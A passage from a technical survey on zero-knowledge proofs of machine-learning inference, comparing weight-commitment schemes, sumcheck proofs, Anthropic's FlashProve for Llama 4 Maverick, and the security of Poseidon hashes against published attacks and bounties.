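| GPT-2 | 1.04× | 1.08× | 1.15× | 1.14× |

LegoSNARK adds at most 5%, Artemis adds at most 8% with KZG and 14% without a trusted setup, and Lunar adds between 14% and 30%. For VGG-16, where Poseidon multiplied the proving time by 11.7, Artemis with KZG adds about 23 seconds. Over the 600 images of the accuracy test, it adds nearly four hours, compared with 34 days for hashing.

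Memory is no longer an obstacle either. For GPT-2, where Poseidon ran out of memory, LegoSNARK added 21 gigabytes to the 528-gigabyte baseline and Artemis added 71. Lunar adds almost no memory.

Verification times differ more.

| Model | KZG, no commitment | LegoSNARK | Artemis | Lunar | No trusted setup, no commitment | Artemis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 9 ms | 10 ms | 9 ms | 40 ms | 1.7 s | 1.7 s |
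| VGG-16 | 9 ms | 11 ms | 12 ms | 49 ms | 0.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Diffusion | 15 ms | 16 ms | 16 ms | 66 ms | 3.1 s | 10.1 s |
| GPT-2 | 9 ms | 10 ms | 11 ms | 40 ms | 8.5 s | 35.2 s |

With KZG, Artemis requires only two additional pairings, while Lunar requires more for every stretch of weights it links, but a 40-millisecond wait won't matter to an auditor. The wait becomes noticeable without a trusted setup. Checking 600 separate proofs about GPT-2 would take almost six hours with Artemis, compared with less than an hour and a half without a commitment.

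So an auditor who accepts the parameters from a public ceremony has little reason to prefer Artemis to LegoSNARK, which generates proofs slightly faster. But Artemis also works without a ceremony. It can use a Pedersen commitment with a hash-based proof system, as Lycklama and colleagues did with ProveKit, although the published commitment then lacks that system's resistance to quantum computers.

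Like a Poseidon hash, a KZG or Pedersen commitment is tied to one field, so a developer who moves to a different curve still has to publish a new commitment.

### Proof systems that open the weights anyway

The percentages above are small partly because Halo2 proofs are slow. For GPT-2, 8% of the baseline is more than five minutes, about 15 times as long as zkGPT takes to prove an entire inference. Faster systems like zkGPT use the sumcheck protocol and tie the proof to the weights without any extra step in a circuit.

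Fiore explains this using *fingerprints*, which are short values computed from data and a random point. Different data almost never have the same fingerprint. The value of the weights' polynomial at a random point is a fingerprint of the weights. A sumcheck proof for a network starts from a fingerprint of the output and works backwards, reducing the claim about each layer's output to claims about the fingerprints of that layer's inputs, including its weights. The output is right if those fingerprints are right.

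The last step of a sumcheck proof is a check that uses the fingerprint of the weights at a random point. A verifier who has the model can compute this fingerprint directly. An auditor who has only a commitment to the weights asks the prover to open it at that point instead. A sumcheck proof therefore already includes the comparison that Artemis adds to a circuit.

These systems usually use a different polynomial, the *multilinear extension*, with one variable for each binary digit of a weight's position. GPT-2's 81.3 million weights need 27 variables, so the total degree is only 27. The chance that a different set of weights passes the check is therefore at most 27/|F|, far lower than with a single-variable polynomial.

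*Seal, Then Sample* and *Sable* each commit to a model once and open the same commitment in every later proof. *Seal, Then Sample* uses a multilinear version of KZG, and *Sable* uses a hash-based commitment.

### What a reused commitment gives away

An opening without a mask reveals one equation about the weights. For the weights 5 and 2, an opening at β = 10 reveals that w₀ + 10w₁ = 25, and one at β = 20 reveals that w₀ + 20w₁ = 45. Only 5 and 2 satisfy both equations. In general, n such openings are enough to determine n weights.

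A popular service could answer 81.3 million requests fairly quickly, but an observer can learn something from far fewer. As with a plain hash, a competitor can test a guess about the weights, here by evaluating a public model's polynomial at β and comparing the result with a single opening. If the developer has fine-tuned only the last layer of a public model, recovering the unknown weights takes only as many openings as that layer has weights.

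Such a leak can occur even if every proof is zero-knowledge on its own. Halo2, for example, fills a few rows of each column with random values, enough to hide the column's contents when one proof opens it. Each new point at which a later proof opens the same commitment gives another equation about the column. The equations soon outnumber the random values, and the security proof for a single use then no longer applies.

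Lycklama and colleagues say this affects EZKL, VerITAS (which proves how a photograph was edited), zk-Cinema (which does something similar for video) and Icefish (a system for genomic data). FlashProve avoids the problem by refreshing its commitment. In EZKL, the problem arises with the option to publish a KZG commitment, which South and colleagues probably used for their benchmark attestations. Their simplest digit classifier has 3,600 weights and the standard test set has 10,000 images, so if every proof opened the same commitment without a new mask, one full attestation could contain enough equations to determine the whole model.

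Artemis avoids the leak by drawing a new μ for each proof. LegoSNARK makes a new internal commitment each time and never opens the published one at a point. In a sumcheck system, according to Fiore, the commitment has to be hiding, and both the opening and the rest of the protocol have to be zero-knowledge. Not all recent systems do this. *Seal, Then Sample* adds no masking and doesn't claim zero knowledge, and *Sable* reserves a place in its format for a hiding mode that its published proofs don't use. Their overhead therefore covers only proving that an answer is correct, and masking would add to it for a developer who wants to keep the weights secret.

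### Weights as constants

A circuit can also contain the weights as constants. In R1CS, multiplying a variable by a constant adds no constraints, so only the non-linear steps of a network need them, not the matrix products. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from the companies Rarimo and Distributed Lab, builds a proof system on this idea. It estimates that a layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs needs about 200,000 gates in Halo2 and 3,700 constraints in Bionetta.

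The verification key belongs to a circuit with exactly these weights, so there is no separate commitment to check. The key takes up about 3 kilobytes and a proof 320 bytes, whatever the size of the network.

To get this saving, the developer has to compile a new circuit and run a new trusted setup each time they retrain the network, and every verifier needs the new key. That would hardly be practical for a model that is fine-tuned every week. KZG parameters don't depend on the weights, so one trusted setup works for every model up to a certain size, and after an update the developer only has to publish a new commitment.

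Bionetta also requires the weights to be public. It is designed for identity checks, in which users prove on their own phones that a private photograph passes a public face-recognition model. Anyone can rebuild the circuit from the published weights and confirm that it contains the right model. An auditor without access to the weights couldn't do this, and would have to take the developer's word for what the circuit contains.

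## What do weight commitments cost in proofs about large language models?

FlashProve, the prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec reports that the commitment then lasts for about 16 million requests. Each proof takes 9 to 59 seconds on one GPU, depending on how many requests the provider proves together. When Lycklama and colleagues hashed the weights inside the proof, they ran out of memory on GPT-2, a model about 5,000 times smaller.

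### From GPT-2 to billions of weights

In 2024, proofs about language models usually used general-purpose circuits. Proving one inference of the slimmed-down GPT-2 with Halo2 took 66 minutes, even without a commitment. zkLLM, from the same year, avoided general-purpose circuits and ran on a GPU. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by the GitHub user dcolley (2026), gives its proving time as about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, 160 times as many as the slimmed-down GPT-2.

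In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier proof systems either couldn't handle the architecture of language models or had far too much overhead. Their system proves a GPT-2 inference in 21.8 seconds, about 180 times faster than the Halo2 circuit, though on a different machine.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, developed mainly at the company Lagrange Labs, that handles larger models. The project's documentation, *deep prove*, lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working. For each model, a proof covers every layer, from the numbers that represent the input tokens to the choice of the next token. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion weights. The documentation also advertises "sublinear proving time in model size", which can't be literally true of an ordinary language model, because the prover has to use every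 weight at least once. It probably means that measured times rose more slowly than the number of weights.

*NANOZK* instead uses a separate constant-size proof for each layer. According to dcolley, verifying a layer takes 24 milliseconds, and the proofs were about 70 times smaller than EZKL's in one comparison. A verifier also has to check that each layer's output is the next layer's input, as with the 24 parts into which Maheri and colleagues split Tiny-ViT.

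All of these systems remained far slower than running the model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than plain inference, and therefore infeasible for large models. The estimate relied on a 2024 paper, so it was probably somewhat out of date.

### Checking a long sum with a few random numbers

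Both zkGPT and DeepProve use the sumcheck protocol, which suits neural networks because matrix products consist of long sums. Take 5 · 3 + 2 · 1 + 4 · 2 + 1 · 6 = 31, where the first number in each pair is a weight and the second is an input. With private weights, R1CS needs a constraint for every product. A sumcheck proves the total in a few rounds, each of which halves the length of the sum. Modulo 103, it goes like this:

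1. **Split the total.** The prover sends the polynomial p(X) = 17 + X − 4X². Its value at 0 is 17, the sum of the first two products, and its value at 1 is 14, the sum of the last two. The verifier checks that 17 + 14 = 31.
2. **Merge the two halves.** The verifier draws a random number, say 10. The prover merges each number u in the first half with its counterpart v in the second, using the rule u + 10(v − u). The weights 5 and 4 become −5, and the weights 2 and 1 become −8. The inputs become −7 and 51.
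3. **Move to the shorter sum.** The prover now has to show that (−5)(−7) + (−8)(51) equals p(10), which is 39.
4. **Repeat.** The prover sends q(X) = 35 + 40X + 32X². The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 35 + 4 = 39 and draws another random number, say 2. The weights merge into 92 and the inputs into 6, and q(2) is 37.
5. **Open the commitment.** The product 92 · 6 is indeed 37. The verifier can work out the 6 from the inputs. For the 92, which is a fingerprint of all four weights, the prover opens the published commitment.

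Suppose the prover claims a total of 32. It has to send a different polynomial in the first step, because the values of the true one add up to 31. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so for at least 101 of the 103 possible random numbers, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. The last claim then doesn't match the opened commitment unless the prover gets lucky in a later round, which is practically impossible in a large field.

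A sum of 4,096 products needs only 12 rounds. The verifier checks a whole matrix product by combining all the outputs using random factors, so that a single sum covers them all. A layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs performs 25 billion multiplications on a text of 1,000 tokens, but the prover's extra work for the sumcheck grows roughly with the 25 million weights and the 10 million input and output values. Rounding and the non-linear steps need separate arguments, usually lookups. A zero-knowledge version also has to mask p and q because they depend on the weights.

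### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, using a public version with 4-bit weights that they converted to integer arithmetic. The fullest account of the measurements outside Anthropic's own documents is a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The process has five steps:

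1. **Commit.** The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. It keeps about 2.15 gigabytes of files for later proofs.
2. **Answer.** The provider answers requests as usual, without waiting for a proof.
3. **Repeat the calculation.** Separate hardware runs the model on the same text and records each matrix product, rounding step and non-linear step.
4. **Prove.** A GPU generates a proof that these steps follow the model's rules and use the committed weights.
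5. **Verify.** The client checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output on an ordinary processor.

Before its first check, a client downloads the commitment and some accompanying proofs. 凤凰网 gives the size as 6.24 megabytes and Pogorelec as 6.5, probably the same figure in binary and decimal units. The client then downloads 18.78 megabytes per request. Verifying a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so a client gains little from a powerful machine.

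Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes the proof system as an *interactive oracle proof* that hash functions turn into a cryptographic proof. In such a proof, the prover writes messages too long to read in full, so the verifier reads only a few random positions in each. The prover commits to each message with a Merkle tree, as in the hash-based commitments of the previous section. The verifier checks the tree outside the proof, so an ordinary hash such as BLAKE2 or SHA-256 is enough. Anthropic says this approach also resists quantum computers.

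Recomputing a Poseidon hash inside the proof would be impractical for a model with 400 billion weights. With one weight per field element, the hash would need about 49 trillion constraints. Packing 63 four-bit weights into each element would reduce this to about 2.8 trillion, including the range checks. At 32 bytes per constraint, the prover would still need 89 terabytes for every proof.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had already proved the same model. The table gives the figures for a single proof.

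| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's hardware | DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100, a data-centre GPU, with 24 CPU cores |
| Text covered | 1,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

The proving times aren't directly comparable, because an H100 is much more powerful than a DGX Spark. The difference in verification matters more to an auditor. Checking a VerInf proof took longer than making it, while FlashProve's proofs are about 5,000 times smaller and several thousand times faster to check.

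### When the one-off cost still matters

Computing FlashProve's commitment takes about as long as generating 250 proofs when the prover handles 24 requests together, so the time is negligible for a busy service but not for a small audit.

| Requests under one commitment | Time to prove them on one GPU | Commitment's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.7 minutes | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 hours | 20% |
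| 100,000 | 11 days | 0.25% |
| 16 million | 4.7 years | 0.002% |

After about 16 million requests, the provider has to make a new commitment, because each opening reveals a little about the encoded weights. This takes 39 minutes, which is negligible next to the several years of GPU work each commitment covers. But the new commitment has a different value, so auditors who relied on the old one need proof that both contain the same weights. A provider that fine-tunes its model every week would have to replace its commitment much sooner, taking another 39 minutes for each version.

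Every proof also repeats some work to show that the calculation used the committed weights. The measurements Razzaq takes from the project's performance guide roughly indicate how much work a group of requests can share.

| Requests proved together | Tokens per second | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 59 s |
| 24 | 111 | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123 | 8.3 s |

A single request takes about 59 seconds to prove, and each further request in a batch of 24 adds only about 7 seconds. About 50 of the first 59 seconds are therefore overhead that barely grows with the batch. Part of this overhead comes from the data for checking the weight commitment, which all the requests share. Another part is probably idle capacity, since a single request doesn't fully use the GPU. The commitment may therefore account for a good deal of the work in a single proof. In a batch of 24, the overhead comes to about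 2 seconds per request, and the model's own computation takes up most of the time. Larger batches bring little further gain, and according to the guide, the result for 64 requests is unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Even 59 seconds would be remarkably fast for a system that rehashed the weights. The saving comes partly from putting 1,024 tokens into one proof, whereas South and colleagues made a separate proof for each token.

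### Proving only the experts that run

Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model. In each of its expert layers, a small component called a router sends each token to one of 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts. An additional expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights.

FlashProve records only the experts that run, so the work of proving a token depends on Maverick's 17 billion active weights. In-circuit hashing would lose this advantage, because recomputing the published hash requires all 400 billion weights. For each token, GPT-2 performs about two operations per weight, while Maverick performs about a twelfth of an operation per weight on average. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore close to the worst case for an in-circuit hash when judged by operations per weight, the measure Lycklama and colleagues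 used to explain their results.

The proof also has to cover the router's choice. Otherwise a provider could use the committed weights but send every token to whichever expert was cheapest to run. FlashProve proves that the router chose correctly without revealing which expert it chose. It also hides the weights and intermediate values, but not the architecture.

The saving applies more to computation than to data. If the tokens in a full window spread evenly over the experts, each expert receives eight, so the prover needs nearly all the weights at some point. The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, far more than fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU. FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU one segment at a time, so one such GPU and about 290 gigabytes of main memory are enough.

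### What 110 tokens per second means

The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the user's prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt, so the system confirmed one output token about every nine seconds.

The lower number understates FlashProve's performance. In another test, each proof checked every token of the reply, with no measurable difference in proving time. This makes sense because a language model that receives a finished text can compute its prediction for every position in a single pass. Once the prover has covered that pass, checking another token requires little more than comparing the prediction with the actual text. In this test, the prover handled 39.1 reply tokens per second, or about 360 per request.

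Anthropic gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM for the same 24 requests, and about 94 times as long as vLLM at the heaviest load tested. According to 凤凰网, the comparison covers only *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads existing text. GPUs usually process tokens faster in this stage than when generating a reply one token at a time, so the overhead is probably lower than 72 times when compared with the full work of writing a reply.

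A 72-fold overhead still keeps a provider from proving every request. If the provider used one GPU for proofs alongside each GPU that serves customers, it could prove roughly one in 72 requests of this kind. Random checks like those Kang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers would be more realistic.

### Why an honest reply can fail the check

FlashProve proves that an integer version of the model gives the highest score to a particular token. Commercial services usually run floating-point models, and the two versions can disagree. In one example from Anthropic, the floating-point model gave a boiling time of 7 minutes, while the integer model scored 8 highest. A client who finds such a mismatch can't immediately tell whether someone tampered with the reply or the two versions rounded differently.

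Random sampling causes more mismatches. Many services draw each token at random, with better chances for higher-scoring tokens, so an honest reply will contain tokens that FlashProve's rule rejects. A provider could avoid both problems by serving the integer model and always choosing the highest-scoring token, but this would change the product that customers use.

The window of 1,024 tokens is also short. Frontier models accept hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens, so the system can't yet cover a long conversation or a large code file. This limits one of Anthropic's examples, in which a provider proves that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for a vulnerability in a software patch and found none. At 110 tokens per second, the proof would take only about two and a half hours of GPU time, but it would have to cover about a thousand short, separate attempts, which are much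 weaker evidence than one long investigation.

Proving after the reply also delays detection of tampering. If an attacker takes over the server, a user may act on a malicious answer before the proof fails, and the provider can't take back secrets already leaked through a reply. This delay matters less to an auditor collecting evidence about past behaviour than to a user who needs immediate protection.

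### How far the formal proofs reach

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics.

The release contains a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++. A Lean proof shows that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But nobody has proved that the fast verifier always gives the same answer as the slow one, or that the Lean version matches the protocol in the technical report. Pogorelec notes that a person still has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the intended guarantees. An auditor with enough time can use the slow verifier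 instead of relying on the C++ code.

The developer has less protection. The prover is ordinary code that has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights through the proof. The formal proof of zero knowledge covers only requests that the provider proves one at a time. Proving requests together raises the speed from 17 to 110 tokens per second, but the team has not yet formally proved that this mode keeps the weights secret. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

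### Attestable's claims

The Israeli company Attestable announced its own proofs of language-model inference and $20 million in seed funding on 11 August 2026. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis of the published numbers, reports that the company claims to have solved practical zero-knowledge proofs, which people had considered impossible. This overstates the novelty, since zkLLM had proved inference with 13 billion weights two years earlier, although its 15 minutes per proof was hardly practical.

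Attestable has a window of 16,000 tokens, about 16 times as long as FlashProve's, and uses integers for the matrix products. The company describes both limits as temporary. The largest model in its published tests is Gemma 4 31B, which has about a thirteenth as many weights as Maverick. The company took the measurements on a single H100, the same type of GPU that Anthropic used, but labels them "alpha results".

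The 16,000-token window would remove one of FlashProve's main limitations if it worked for a model of Maverick's size, but a test on a smaller model can't show whether it does. A customer would also need to know how long the commitment takes, how large it is and how often the company has to renew it. FlashProve's prover and verifiers are open source, so outsiders can repeat those measurements.

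## Are circuit-friendly hashes secure enough to bind a developer, and are they still needed?

A published hash binds a developer only if the developer cannot find two models that share it. The developer can choose both files, so any matching pair will do, and finding one takes about 2^128 attempts with a good 256-bit hash. In many other uses, a hash has to stop an outsider from matching a value that somebody else has chosen, which takes about 2^256 attempts. For the same reason, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, but the chance that anyone else in the group shares one particular person's birthday is only about 6%.

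Two files with the same hash help the developer only if both are working models. This requirement gives an auditor little protection, because a large network has many weights whose last digits hardly affect its answers, and the developer can vary those digits freely in search of a match.

The timing of an attack also matters. Suppose a developer publishes a file's hash in 2026 and cryptographers learn to find collisions in 2036. To swap the file, the developer would have to find a different one that matches the published hash, which usually remains much harder than finding a collision. Researchers first produced collisions for MD5, an old hash function, in 2004, but two decades later they still had no practical way to match a given hash. Commitments that a developer makes after learning of a collision attack are not binding, however, and the developer may learn of it before anyone else. A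 court that relies on the audit in 2036 therefore needs a hash that was very unlikely to have a secret collision attack in 2026.

Elliptic-curve commitments fail worse, because breaking the curve also lets a developer reopen old commitments. This risk became more pressing in December 2026. *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) reports that three US agencies urged organisations to move to quantum-resistant cryptography faster, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Four days later, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system that privacy apps such as Tornado Cash use (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash's proofs run on the BN254 curve, so the weakness is probably in that curve and not in a hash. If so, an auditor can no longer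 rely on KZG commitments over BN254.

### Bounties on weakened versions of Poseidon

Cryptographers trust a hash mainly because many people have tried to break it and failed. The competition that produced the SHA-3 standard started with 64 submissions, and published attacks eliminated dozens of them before a design called Keccak won in 2012. Poseidon dates from 2019 and has had much less scrutiny.

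To speed this up, the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds research on the Ethereum blockchain, announced a $500,000 fund for attacks on Poseidon (IACR, 2024). By May 2026, Khovratovich put the budget at more than $1.5 million, most of it for a collision prize. These figures are upper limits, not amounts paid. Khovratovich is one of Poseidon's designers and helps to run the initiative, but the designers take no part in decisions about grants and bounties.

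Many of the challenges use the *CICO problem*, short for "constrained input, constrained output". The attacker has to find an input to the permutation that has zeros in certain positions and whose output also has zeros in certain positions. For a good permutation, nothing should work better than trial and error, which takes about 2^255 attempts if the attacker has to make one 255-bit element of the output zero.

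The challenge versions have fewer rounds than the real hash. When the 2025 programme closed, teams had solved versions over the 255-bit BLS12-381 field with 8 and 9 partial rounds, but not 11. The recommended version has 57. Over the 64-bit Goldilocks field, teams had solved 10 partial rounds but not 13. Successful claims totalled $69,000. A French team (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2026, *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances*) solved the first three challenges for two 31-bit versions of Poseidon2 and the first two for the 255-bit Poseidon, though another team had already claimed one of those.

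Attackers have got further with Poseidon over the 31-bit KoalaBear field. The standard version has 8 full and 20 partial rounds. In April 2026 somebody solved the CICO challenge for 6 full and 6 partial rounds, and a submission for 8 partial rounds followed in May. In another contest, entrants look for a polynomial equation that the hash's outputs always satisfy. Such an equation would show that the outputs aren't random, but wouldn't by itself produce a collision. In *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, Ivezic reports that the record in this contest rose from 7 partial rounds in early June to 12 by late July.

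The collision prize is the part of the initiative closest to what an auditor needs. To win it, an entrant must find two inputs to the KoalaBear version, with all its rounds, whose hashes agree in their first few elements.

| Matching elements | Prize | Attempts needed by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $32,000, claimed 6 April 2026 | about 2^46.5 |
| 4 | $64,000 | about 2^62 |
| 5 | $128,000 | about 2^77.5 |
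| 6 | $256,000 | about 2^93 |
| 7 | $512,000 | about 2^108.5 |

The last column is calculated from the birthday argument, with 31 bits per element. By this estimate, the April claim is weak evidence against Poseidon, because anyone with enough rented computers could also find a three-element match for a perfect hash. A claim of a six- or seven-element match would have been alarming, but nobody had made one by 1 August 2026, when the Foundation paused the prize. Ivezic knew of no published practical break of a recommended Poseidon version with all its rounds.

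### How much margin is left?

Poseidon2, the version with simpler matrices, has fared less well in the initiative. Merz and Rodríguez García (2026), in *Skipping Class*, use the structure of those matrices to get past several rounds with little computation. For one recommended version with a claimed security of 128 bits, they reduced the work needed for the best algebraic collision attack by a factor of 2^106. The attack still doesn't bring this version below 128 bits, so earlier attacks of this type must have needed at least 2^234 operations. The paper therefore removed much of the very large margin that the designers had left against such attacks.

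Merz and Rodríguez García also found that computing a preimage, an input with a given hash, can be easier than solving the corresponding CICO problem. Researchers had often used the CICO problem to judge how secure these hashes are, so this finding undermines some of the earlier evidence for their security. Merz and Rodríguez García say Poseidon2 can be repaired without making it slower.

The original Poseidon resists the attack better because its matrices are MDS. A matrix's *branch number* is the smallest total number of non-zero elements in any non-zero input and its output. For an MDS matrix acting on 16 elements, it is 17. Khovratovich shows that an attack of this type can skip four rounds only if the branch number is at most 16, so an MDS matrix rules out a four-round skip. The same argument would allow a three-round skip for any branch number up to 31, but nobody has found one or shown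 that it is impossible.

The Foundation responded by moving its 2026 bounties from Poseidon2 back to the original Poseidon. According to Ivezic, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had already said in February that it might be necessary to add rounds to Poseidon2 or return to Poseidon.

Some users think these worries are too general. A developer who uses a binary-field version of Poseidon2 in production argues in *Poseidon2b is secure!*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, that nobody can call a hash secure or insecure without naming the field, the width and the number of rounds. The main attack in *Skipping Class* applies to states of 12 to 24 elements, while the developer's state has four. By the developer's calculation, the one attack in the paper that applies to this version would take about 2^410 operations. This is a fair reply, but it covers only known attacks, as the developer concedes.

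Bhati, Tariq and Ashur (2026), in *How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction*, question the usual estimates of how much computation an attack takes. For a KoalaBear version with 6 full and 10 partial rounds, the usual method puts the most demanding step of an attack at about 2^560 bit operations, while they estimate about 2^121. They tested their approach on a version with only 3 full and 8 partial rounds. In under five minutes on a 96-thread server, they completed a calculation that the usual estimates put far out of reach.

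The paper also reports attacks on up to 28 of 31 rounds, but these are further from a break than the round count suggests. The attacked version has only one full round at the start instead of four, and the attack solves a CICO problem with a single 31-bit element. Anyone can solve that problem for any permutation by trying about two billion inputs, whereas a real commitment over this field relies on about eight such elements. The paper matters because it criticizes the kind of estimates designers use to decide how many rounds a hash needs. If the estimates are too high, the safety margin is smaller than the designers believe.

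Other findings are more reassuring. Ivezic cites work by three cryptographers, including two of Poseidon's designers, that confirms the overall security of Poseidon and Poseidon2 against the algebraic attacks they analysed. A project affiliated with the Norwegian research institute Simula found no sign of weakness in the versions in use, although some other versions were weaker than expected. Yet Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”* describes the hash's security as "currently unclear".

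Attacks by AI have made little difference to Poseidon so far. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had reduced the estimated work needed to break HAWK-512, a proposed signature scheme, from 2^150 to at most 2^108. Ivezic notes that the same release included an attack on Poseidon that was less than ten times better than earlier ones. A tenfold improvement would remove only about three bits of security.

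For an audit that matters for a few years, Poseidon over a 255-bit field is probably strong enough. The Halo2-based audit systems use fields of about this size, where attackers have solved only a small fraction of the recommended rounds. Poseidon is a poorer choice than SHA-256 for a record that has to last for decades, because SHA-256 has had about 25 years of public analysis, while researchers still disagree, after two years of bounties, about how to estimate the computation needed to attack Poseidon.

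### Who chooses the matrix?

Anyone who uses Poseidon has to choose a field, a width, round constants and a mixing matrix, whereas SHA-256 is fixed. A dishonest developer could exploit these choices.

Jo (2026), in *Midpoint Reset*, found a collision in the full 28-round KoalaBear version, with all sixteen output elements matching. The collision uses a special matrix that Jo constructed to fit the existing round constants, so it doesn't affect the standard matrix. The special matrix is MDS and passes the prescribed checks, so an auditor who examined only the matrix would find nothing wrong. Jo's method also works for a family of parameters.

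A developer who supplied such a matrix could know two colliding inputs before publishing any hash. The auditor therefore has to check how the parameters were generated as well as the parameters themselves. Poseidon's designers generate theirs with a public procedure, which an auditor can rerun to compare the results. A developer should not choose its own matrix, just as it should not generate the secret parameters for a KZG commitment alone.

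Even with good parameters, a mistake in the code can produce collisions. In March 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-32129* (2026) described such a mistake in soroban-poseidon, a software package for smart contracts. If a program supplied fewer elements than the hash takes in at once, the package filled the gap with zeros. With a three-element state, the hash takes in two elements at a time, so the messages (5) and (5, 0) had the same hash. Finding this collision requires no cryptanalysis, and studying the permutation wouldn't have revealed it, because the permutation worked correctly.

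Proper padding prevents the problem by marking where a message ends. Exploit Intel's *CVE 2026 32129* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. The package's code for Poseidon2, the hash with the weaker design, was unaffected. If the public architecture fixed the number of weights, the developer couldn't add a zero at the end, which would limit the damage to a model audit. An auditor who accepted a file of any length wouldn't have this protection.

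Switching to a standard hash doesn't remove this kind of risk, because the proof system's own code can have flaws too. Ivezic reports that in March 2026 the security company OtterSec found the same flaw in how six systems for proving general programs applied the Fiat–Shamir transform. One of the six was Binius64, which proves standard hashes.

### Ethereum drops Poseidon

On 13 August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that the planned redesign of Ethereum's base layer would use SHA or BLAKE instead of Poseidon. Drake called the work on Poseidon an eight-year, eight-figure rabbit hole. No attack had forced the decision. Drake explained that the field had needed "hash-friendly SNARKs" more than SNARK-friendly hashes.

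Ethereum had wanted Poseidon as part of its plans to protect against quantum computers. Its nearly 900,000 validators, the participants who vote on new blocks, sign their votes with elliptic-curve signatures that a large quantum computer could forge. A hash-based signature would be about 3,000 bytes long instead of 96, so the network would need to combine many signatures into one short proof. Checking each signature takes about 160 hashes, and each validator votes once every 32 slots of 12 seconds, so the proofs would have to cover about 374,000 hashes per second. A hash with a hundred times as many constraints as Poseidon would have been impractical at that rate.

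*Binary-field* proof systems changed this by using fields built up from two numbers, 0 and 1. In the smallest such field, 1 + 1 = 0, so addition is the same as XOR and multiplication is the same as AND. The values are already bits, so the XOR of two 32-bit numbers, which takes 98 constraints over a large prime field, is an addition that needs no constraints. ANDs and the carries in SHA-256's additions still need them. The proof system switches to a much larger binary field, often with 2^128 elements, for the random tests.

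Benjamin Diamond and Jim Posen showed with Binius, which they presented in 2025, that this works well in practice. *report q1*, a set of benchmark notes on proof systems, lists a proving time of 103 milliseconds for a SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes with Binius64, a later implementation of Binius. On phones, the same kind of proof took about 5 seconds and 22 to 45 megabytes of memory.

### Flock's rates

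*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, June 2026) presents a binary-field system for proving large batches of hashes. It proves SHA-256 hashes more than nine times as fast as Binius64 and more than 500 times as fast as the best elliptic-curve system in the paper's tests. The table shows its speed on one core of an Apple M4 Max, a laptop processor. A call is one run of the hash's basic function, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

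| Hash | Calls proved per second | Input per call | Input per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,100 | 64 bytes | 5.3 MB |
| Keccak-256 | 30,700 | 136 bytes | 4.2 MB |
| SHA-256 | 42,100 | 64 bytes | 2.7 MB |

With ten cores, Flock proves more than 660,000 BLAKE3 calls per second. According to Rothblum, proving a hash on one core takes about 170 times as long as computing it for SHA-256, and about 245 times as long for Keccak. The baseline computes one hash at a time and doesn't use the processor's special instructions for SHA-256 and SHA-3, so the overhead would be higher against a faster baseline.

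A model with 200 gigabytes of weights fills about 3 billion blocks of 64 bytes. At Flock's ten-core rate for BLAKE3, proving one call per block would take roughly 80 minutes. This estimate is extrapolated from a benchmark and covers only the hashing. It excludes running the model inside a proof, showing that the model used the hashed weights, and keeping those weights secret. By contrast, Lycklama and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to hash only 3.5 million weights with SHA-256 in Halo2.

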